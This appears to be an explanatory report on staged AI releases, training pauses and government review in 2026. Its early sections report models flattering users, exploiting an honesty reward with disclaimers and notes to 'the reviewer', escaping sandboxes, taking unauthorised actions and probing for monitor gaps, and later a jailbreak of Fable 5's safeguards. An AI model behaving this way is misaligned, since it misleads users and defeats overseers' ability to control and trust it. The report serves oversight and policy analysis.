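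OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this reward could favour flattery. OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Most of the evidence before release favoured the update. It did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the favourable results against a few testers' doubts and released the update.

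An average can easily hide this kind of harm. If an update pleases 50,000 more of its million users but encourages 500 to stop taking necessary medicine, approval rises by five percentage points, and the developer will notice the 500 only if it looks for them.

OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. The updated model encouraged people's doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had enough evidence to change the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

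OpenAI then said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before each release and let some users volunteer for an earlier trial. The new rule gives testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI still has to decide which doubts are serious enough. Its later decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is at least consistent with the rule.

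Developers can also reverse an upgrade during training, when a mistake has much less serious consequences. In February 2026, Anthropic was training Mythos Preview partly with a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model learned to exploit this reward by adding many disclaimers. It also began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a saved version from before the problem, and changed the tasks that had taught the behaviour, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

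### Fixing OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had more to repair in the long-running model that had escaped its sandbox. While some staff had monitored access to the model, it took actions outside its authorised limits that the existing tests had not anticipated. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Controls that checked one action at a time could miss a series of actions that each seemed acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

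OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes. It turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving on these tests also led to safer behaviour in use. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them for longer. It added a monitor that examined the whole sequence of actions and could pause the session until the user had reviewed it. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

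The company then reran the model in copies of the situations where it had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unauthorised actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, with continued monitoring. By 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It was still adjusting the monitor, which it had deliberately made cautious, to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

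The replay is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI used a small set of cases and did not publish how many failures the safeguards caught. The model could also behave differently from one replay to the next, so if it repeats a failure only half the time, a replay without that failure may just mean that the model did not attempt it. Several weeks of actual use is better evidence because it could reveal new failures as well as known ones.

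The repair also did not cover everything OpenAI's models were doing. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its most important training runs, and later acknowledged that it had not monitored some other runs with tools. The attack on Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity test that same July.

Anthropic had a similar gap. In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set conditions each team had to meet before returning to its usual work. Most teams had met them by early summer. But in July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run by outside partners. A misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations.

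Anthropic later concluded that its pre-release audits had not revealed how severe the models' alignment problems were. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a task with no permitted solution, which should show whether a model stops or goes beyond its limits.

### The training pauses of 2026

These incidents led both companies to pause some work before any new model reached the public. Some pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful results. Others affected tests or pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data.

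| Company and period | What it paused | What had to happen before it resumed | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Stronger research security and wider monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment and new security requirements | Restarted on 28 August |
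| Anthropic, summer | Cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Better monitoring, stronger sandboxes and rules for outside testers | Tests and most training resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | Delayed until at least January |

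OpenAI's first pause, immediately after the Hugging Face attack, stopped only research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new requirements, including better isolation from the internet and automatic monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol were trained or tested with tools.

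Under one requirement, the monitor would alert the safety, security and research teams if it found a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. For alignment, OpenAI required "more evidence" from smaller training runs but gave no comparable number. It restarted the largest run ten days after announcing that it was on hold, but kept some smaller experiments paused.

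The new controls had their first known serious failure just over three weeks later, when the agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September got through a gap in the network restrictions. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), relaying OpenAI's account, reports that the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI had taken much longer to discover the Hugging Face attack. But if the run then continued for two hours, as California alleges, and the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI missed its 30-minute limit.

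Early reports disagreed about the reason for the second pause. Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian report, *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, attributed it to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing those cases. However, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the pause lasted 11 days, which would put its start on 20 September, the day of the escape. The escape was therefore probably the immediate reason.

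OpenAI decided not to restart the affected training run, in which the rewards had already penalised such escapes. It planned a new run with more alignment measures instead. OpenAI's condition for resuming its other work was that it be confident in the additional safeguards, which gave outsiders no way to judge whether it had resumed too early.

The work during the pause was more specific than the condition. OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems, which found ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. Engineers fixed the weaknesses and tightened network restrictions. OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a more difficult route, or one that the monitors would notice too late.

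METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when they reported in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

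Anthropic set more concrete conditions for some of its work. It told Axios that the summer pauses gave it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Before restarting outside tests, it required partners to agree to check each sandbox, confirm that the task had a solution, tell the model what was off limits, and stop any run that exceeded those limits. Some training environments stayed paused until a person reviewed them, and others until Anthropic updated their monitor.

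The company had already tried a more thorough pause in April. For about a month, it froze changes to the tasks, or environments, used in reinforcement learning while it rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of these environments for problems such as impossible tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated each one only after fixing it. This exit condition was useful because it applied to each environment separately, but it still depended on good reviewers, and Anthropic later found that some had wrongly dismissed the automated warnings.

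Anthropic also tested whether these flaws were worth fixing by training a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model became willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to get a high score. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that flawed training tasks can cause such behaviour, though Anthropic does not claim they were the only cause of its July incidents.

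OpenAI has since resumed releasing models, including GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It has adopted safety requirements that may delay future launches but has not announced a general halt, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The company expects to need more pauses as its models improve.

Anthropic's latest pause is longer and did not follow an incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Dozens of engineers have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees will follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay.

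UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that, besides pausing public releases, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to develop its successors, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. Anthropic may lengthen this wait. It has also delayed pretraining a new model, and Amodei says the company will extend that delay if he is not satisfied by January. Anthropic has not published what result would satisfy him.

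## How governments decide

In staged releases, governments both review AI models that private companies want to sell and approve systems for their own agencies, such as software that helps decide who gets a disability benefit. A government reviewing a private model has to judge dangers to the whole public, and it usually knows less about the model than the company does. An agency has more control over a system it runs itself, but the people it makes decisions about usually can't go elsewhere. In the United States, the rules for agencies' own systems are public and fairly detailed, while most of the rules for reviewing private models are secret.

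### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its third section sets up a voluntary three-step review of models that are very good at hacking.

1. **Designation.** Officials develop a classified set of hacking tests and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses it. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
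2. **Access.** The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. **Partners.** The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The threshold concerns only cyberattacks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

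Summaries of the order differ on which event the 30 days come before. The order's text puts them before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", as does McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) puts them before "deployment", and the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) puts them before the models are "released more broadly".

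The difference could add weeks to a launch. Suppose a developer plans four weeks of testing with trusted partners before it releases a model to the public. If the government takes its full 30 days first, as the text allows, the public gets the model 58 days after the government does. If the 30 days only had to come before public release, the government and the partners could test the model at the same time, and the public would wait 30 days. But the slower sequence gives the government a chance to find a serious flaw before any outside customer has the model.

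Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer much less. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Trump called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

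The order sets a time limit for the review but doesn't specify what happens if the government finds a problem. It sets no standard that a model must pass, requires no fixes and gives the government no power to delay a launch. It also bars interpreting the section as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

That clause prevents officials from using this section of the order to create a licensing system, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

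Lawyers also doubted that the review would stay voluntary in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) said the government might use early access to win concessions from developers, and warned that it could widen or narrow a secret threshold without telling the public. Taft wrote in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) that participation might become an industry norm. A company that wants federal contracts may find it hard to refuse a review.

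### The suspension of Fable 5

The order was a week old when Anthropic released Fable 5.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspends them worldwide |
| 14 June | Cybersecurity experts publish an open letter against the controls |
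| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred every foreign national from both models, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so everyone lost access. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that it involved a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had reported.

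The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a congressional letter to the Commerce Secretary from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, describes the action as a licence requirement on the public distribution of a model and a significant new use of these powers. Export controls were a poor fit for the problem because an American criminal could exploit a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, while a French engineer protecting a hospital in Ohio would lose access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality. Such checks would let a company obey a similar order without suspending access for everyone, but they would not stop American attackers.

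Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government said it was protecting national security because hostile actors might use a jailbreak to get past the safeguards. This was a reasonable worry on 12 June. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting security holes. Only safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities in Fable 5, and Amazon had got past some of those safeguards within days.

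Officials reading Amazon's report could not be sure how much else the technique would unlock. Suppose they thought there was a 2% chance that it unlocked the model's full hacking ability, and that attackers would then do $10 billion of damage. The expected damage would be $200 million, which could easily justify taking the model offline for a few days while experts checked. As reassuring results came in, officials would lower their estimate of the chance, and the same calculation would favour restoring the model.

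Anthropic had reassuring evidence from the start. It said the security holes in the report were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. Its later tests supported this, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and other researchers could have repeated the comparison quickly if the government had given them the report.

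### The defenders' letter

The open letter of 14 June was addressed to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. SC Media reports that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, led the group behind it. Infosecurity Magazine counted 54 signatories, and the Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) counted more than 100 by 16 June.

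The signatories argued that the models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting security holes, since GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi had similar abilities. They also said the jailbreak allowed only secure code review, which means checking a program for holes in order to fix them, and that this should not count as an offensive skill. They wrote in the letter that the controls had "taken the best models away from defenders" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). They asked the government to lift them and to assess AI risks through an "open, scientific and transparent process" in future.

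The comparison with other models is the letter's best argument, and Anthropic's tests support it. The point about code review is weaker because an attacker can use the same review to find security flaws. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit what it found.

The signatories' complaint about losing the best models partly conflicts with their claim that the models weren't uniquely good. If other tools could do much the same work, defenders lost fairly little by going without Fable 5 for 19 days. The better Fable 5 was than those tools, the more a jailbreak could have helped attackers. The complaint is much stronger for Mythos 5, because only vetted partners had access to it, and suspending it took a powerful tool from defenders but not from any known attacker. The government restored Mythos 5 first, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

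### How Fable 5 came back

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing centre within the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought this of the old safeguards, it is unclear why the public had to wait for the new ones.

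Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It would assign technical staff to help test them, quickly report serious jailbreaks to the government, and provide computing power for government research. According to Bove, Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Neither side has said which of these steps were necessary to end the controls, so another company in the same position would not know what it had to do.

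The government's relationship with Anthropic was already bad. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. According to Defense One, the two sides were still in court over the designation when the controls took effect. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Dario Amodei had resisted. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon dispute affected the decision, but a published standard would have helped the government show that it was treating Anthropic like any other company.

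### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, the day the government let Mythos 5 return to some organisations, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and described what the models could do. At the officials' request, it offered the models first to a small group of partners and told the government who those partners were. It released the models generally on 9 July.

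It's unclear how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with officials. But The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (cited in McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). If he was right, officials could veto individual customers. That would go further than the June order, under which developers and the government choose partners together.

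OpenAI complied but argued that such a process should not become the long-term default. It accepted the preview as the best way to reach a wider release within weeks, while officials worked out a repeatable process. The company also wanted to use the preview to find out whether its safeguards blocked too much legitimate work.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government intervened | Three days after public release | Before public release |
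| How it intervened | Export controls | A request |
| Who had access at first | Nobody outside Anthropic | A small group of partners |
| Time until general access | 19 days | 13 days |

The waits were about the same length, but OpenAI's customers didn't lose anything they already had. Anthropic's customers had three days to start relying on Fable 5 and then lost it without warning. A review before release is therefore much less disruptive than a ban after it, even for a company that dislikes both.

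### What standard did the government apply?

The government has not published the standard it used in either case. It may have refused to tolerate any known jailbreak. That standard would explain the suspension of Fable 5, but it would also keep every frontier model off the market if Anthropic is right that making a model immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Fable 5 came back with a classifier that still missed Amazon's technique in a small fraction of cases.

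Governments could also use the test of marginal risk. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right, the government had little reason under this test to suspend Fable 5 for more than a few days.

Officials may instead have used hacking ability as their threshold, as the June order does. That would explain why they took an interest in both models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit security holes, while generating about a third as much text. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so officials already knew roughly how good its successors might be at hacking. They still let Anthropic release Fable 5 and acted only after they learned of the jailbreak.

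The explanation that fits best is that the government considered both the model's abilities and its safeguards. It seems to have accepted public access to a model with dangerous skills until it doubted that the safeguards would hold. This rule is sensible and close to the one in OpenAI's own framework, but in both cases nobody has said how strong the safeguards must be. The jailbreak scoring system that Anthropic is drafting with other companies could help officials judge severity if they adopt it.

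Officials had to improvise in June because the order gave them until 1 August to design the review. This partly excuses the government, but only for the period before officials finished the framework.

### A finished but unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete. The hacking tests and the threshold are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House declined to publish the framework, although it is unclassified. The official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the government would make it public, according to tportal's Croatian-language article *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*.

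OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft of the framework, but developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A company that has read the framework can allow time for a review and prepare the evidence officials will want, while a smaller competitor may not know whether its next model is likely to need a review. Leaving out open-model developers is also bad for safety, because they can't switch off an open-weight model after release and so need advice beforehand more than companies that can.

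The government has since used the framework at least once. Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. The review was voluntary, but he said "we of course did it" and called the process productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. CBS News noted that neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. Outsiders therefore don't know whether officials asked OpenAI to change anything, or whether they considered Astra's ability to evade monitoring, which a test of hacking skill might not measure.

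There is a good argument for keeping the tests secret. Developers could train their models to do well on published questions, or to do badly to stay below the threshold. Attackers could also learn which skills worry the government most. But these risks don't apply to publishing the procedure. The White House could publish how long reviews take, who decides and what happens after a model crosses the threshold, while keeping every test question classified. Stan reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right has called for publication. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has also called for it.

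Secrecy also makes the public more dependent on the government's testers, whose position has weakened. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope that a closer link to the president will bring it more money. When a company says that federal testers praised its safeguards, as Anthropic did, outsiders have no published report to check.

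In September, the administration added a second voluntary scheme, which the president described as "self-policing". Six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The June framework provides for examining individual models before release, while the accord covers how companies manage all their models.

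At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors may therefore start up to a month before the companies have settled the standards to be checked. With these dates, the public can at least see whether the companies keep this part of their promise.

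### Rules for the government's own systems

Federal agencies follow a different set of rules when they use AI themselves. The main ones are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued on 3 April. The memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster but requires extra precautions for "high-impact" uses.

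A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. If software scores applications for disability benefits and a clerk usually follows the score, the use can be high-impact even though the clerk makes the final decision. OMB presumes many uses qualify, including diagnosing patients, predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend and detecting benefit fraud. An official who thinks one of these uses does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

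Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

1. **Test the system before using it**, in a way that reflects what will happen in practice. If a vendor won't reveal how its model works, the agency can send it test cases and check the answers.
2. **Write an impact assessment** covering the expected benefits, the quality of the data, the costs and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and a named person must sign to accept the risk.
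3. **Monitor the system** for problems that appear after it goes into use, including those caused by changes in the data or the setting.
4. **Train the staff** who use it to interpret its output.
5. **Keep people in charge**, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Offer human review and appeals** to people harmed by a decision, where appropriate.
7. **Collect feedback** from users and the public.

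Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

These rules are more specific than anything the government has published about frontier models. A named official must take responsibility, and people who are harmed can challenge the result. The fourth practice is meant to prevent the kind of untrained review that failed in the British visa case.

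The memorandum does not set an acceptable failure rate. An agency could find that its software wrongly rejects 4% of eligible applicants, record this in the impact assessment and have an official accept the error rate. The independent reviewer works for the same agency and can object, but cannot block the decision under the memorandum. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its minimum practices.

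### Waivers and pilots

An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of the practices. The officer must find, in writing, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A veterans' hospital might use the first ground, arguing that months of further testing would lead to deaths because its sepsis alarm already detects cases that doctors miss. The second ground is much broader, and an agency short of staff might try to use it for almost any practice that takes time.

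The memorandum limits waivers. The chief AI officer must make the decision personally, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that it is still justified. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it. Agencies that use high-impact AI to hire staff must likewise either follow the practices or seek a waiver, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gives them an example of how to justify one.

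A pilot does not need a waiver to be exempt from the minimum practices if it meets four conditions. It must be limited in scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify it and keep a central record of it. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still follow the minimum practices "where practicable".

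Some exemption makes sense, because agencies need small trials to produce evidence for impact assessments, and a shadow run can't wrongly reject anyone. But the exemption also covers pilots that decide real cases. If an agency tried its software on 5,000 benefit claims and the software wrongly rejected 2% of the applicants, a hundred people would lose money they are entitled to. Other laws may let them appeal, but the memorandum guarantees appeals in a pilot only where the agency finds them practicable.

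The first condition is also vague. "Limited" could mean six weeks in one office or two years in 20 states, and nothing requires the agency to set an end date. An agency that expects trouble meeting the full requirements therefore has a reason to keep calling its system a pilot.

Publicity may discourage this a little. The memorandum requires public summaries of waivers but not of pilots. However, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to include pilots in the inventory of AI uses they submit to OMB. OMB can then at least ask why an entry remains a pilot year after year.

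### Sandboxes and real-world tests in the European Union

The EU's AI Act offers two ways to try a high-risk system before it meets all the usual requirements. One is a regulatory sandbox, where a company or public body develops and tests its system under a national authority's supervision, following a plan they both agreed on. The authority gives advice and can stop the tests if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce.

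A participant that follows the plan and the authority's advice in good faith is protected from fines under the Act but remains liable for harm to other people. This division of risk is useful because participants can admit flaws to the regulator without being punished for them, but still have a financial reason to avoid hurting anyone. At the end, the authority writes a report that the participant can use when seeking approval for the system.

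Article 60 allows tests in real conditions outside a sandbox, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and public benefits. The provider must send a plan to the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the rules on products already in use. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the provider can usually go ahead, unless national law requires explicit approval. A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it once by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why.

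People taking part must normally give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must fix the problem immediately or suspend the test until it has done so.

| | US federal pilot of high-impact AI | EU real-world test under Article 60 |
|---|---|---|
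| Who approves it | The agency's own chief AI officer | A market surveillance authority, sometimes by not replying |
| Longest duration | "Limited", with no figure | Six months, plus one extension of up to six |
| Consent | A chance to opt in and out, when possible | Required, with an exception for some police uses |
| Reversing decisions | No specific rule for pilots | The provider must be able to reverse or disregard them |

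The EU's rules would give much better protection to the 100 people whose claims the software wrongly rejected, because they would have agreed to take part and the agency would have to be able to undo the decisions. But people who fear that the software will treat them badly may refuse, so the agency would learn less about the applicants the software is most likely to harm. Others may agree only because they worry that refusing will delay their money, even though the Act says that withdrawing must not count against them. The American exemption avoids the problem of refusals, since an agency can include everyone if opting out isn't possible, but it gives people less choice.

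The 30-day rule is the weakest part of the EU's scheme. It prevents a slow authority from blocking useful tests, but an overworked one could approve a dangerous test without reading the plan. In that case, the limit on how long a test can run matters more, because it ends the test even if no official ever reviews it.

The Act originally required each member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with others. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved that deadline to 2 August 2027. They also postponed most requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Until those dates, a provider can put many of these systems into full use without meeting the requirements, so it has less reason to accept the limits of a supervised trial.

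## What evaluations of past staged releases found

Enough systems have now gone through staged release to check the case for it against what happened afterwards. For each system, evaluators can ask whether the developer stated the flaw beforehand, whether anything limited the harm, whether the early stage revealed what mattered, and whether the upgrade fixed it.

### GPT-2

OpenAI said at the start that people could use GPT-2 to write convincing fake news and spam, which was the model's main flaw. OpenAI then used the nine-month staged release to find out how convincing the text was, whether anyone could detect it, and whether people were misusing the model.

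Two Cornell researchers tested how convincing GPT-2's writing was by having it continue a real *New York Times* article and keeping the most readable results. According to Solaiman and colleagues, people found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger versions was about 75%, statistically similar to the real article's. A second study used stories that were not hand-picked, and its credibility scores encouraged OpenAI to publish the largest version. In that study, people who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

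Both studies found little difference in credibility between the two largest versions, so most of the increase had already come with the 774-million-parameter version released in August.

A simple classifier could tell text by the smallest version of GPT-2 from human writing 88% of the time, but only 74% of the time for the largest version (guessing would give 50%). OpenAI then built a better detector, which was about 95% accurate on the largest version. Suppose a newspaper used it to screen 10,000 articles, 100 of them written by GPT-2, and it was 95% accurate on both human and GPT-2 text. It would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 human articles, so 84% of the flagged articles would be false positives. OpenAI thought the detector was too inaccurate to use alone, and acknowledged that publishing it could help people evade it.

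OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 mainly by watching public forums. The people it saw discussing misuse had little technical skill, and most of the discussion had died down by May. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model, but it could not put significant resources into tracking state-backed and other highly capable groups. Its monitoring was therefore more likely to detect misuse by unskilled people than by these groups. An OpenAI partner also found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, so the lack of observed misuse did not mean that misuse was difficult.

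No later version fixed the flaw. Each one produced more convincing text than the last, and OpenAI responded by helping other people detect it.

### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services using only published government guidance. The British government unit that developed it widened access in four steps.

| Stage | Users | Questions | What the developer did next |
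|---|---|---|---|
| Private pilot, 2023 | About 1,000 | No figure | Worked on accuracy and safety |
| Web pilot, from 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | Let Chat ask about ambiguous requests |
| App pilot, four weeks | 641 | 2,670 | Opened Chat to all users of the government's app |
| Unpublicised launch, 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 | More than 15,000 | Launched officially on 14 May |

Nearly 70% of users in the first pilot of GOV.UK Chat found its answers useful, according to UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK*. The pilot also exposed problems with accuracy and safety, which *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says the Government Digital Service's data scientists then set out to fix.

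The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, so many of the failures were answers that left something out. The Service does not report how many failures were serious. An answer that omits a useful link and one that gives the wrong deadline for a visa application both count as inaccurate. If the 10% failure rate applied to all 15,000 questions asked in the first weeks after launch, about 1,500 of them got a flawed answer.

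It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the pilots. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the developer credits both its own staff and better underlying models, and that it had switched from the technology behind ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude. A team that waited two years and launched with Claude, without any pilots, might have got some of the same gain. The clarifying questions are better evidence for staging. In the web pilot, people phrased questions in ways that Chat could not answer with confidence, and some got no answer. The developer saw this by watching real users and changed the product in response. Chat now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

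The satisfaction figures are weaker evidence. In the app pilot, 73% of people surveyed found Chat useful, apparently a small improvement on the first pilot. But the developer analysed only 45 responses from the app, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 59% to 84%.

The safeguards also stopped all 508 recorded attempts to jailbreak Chat during the two public pilots. By the rule of three, which applies to tests with no failures, the success rate for similar attempts is likely below about 0.6%. Any attack that succeeded without anyone noticing would not be in the count.

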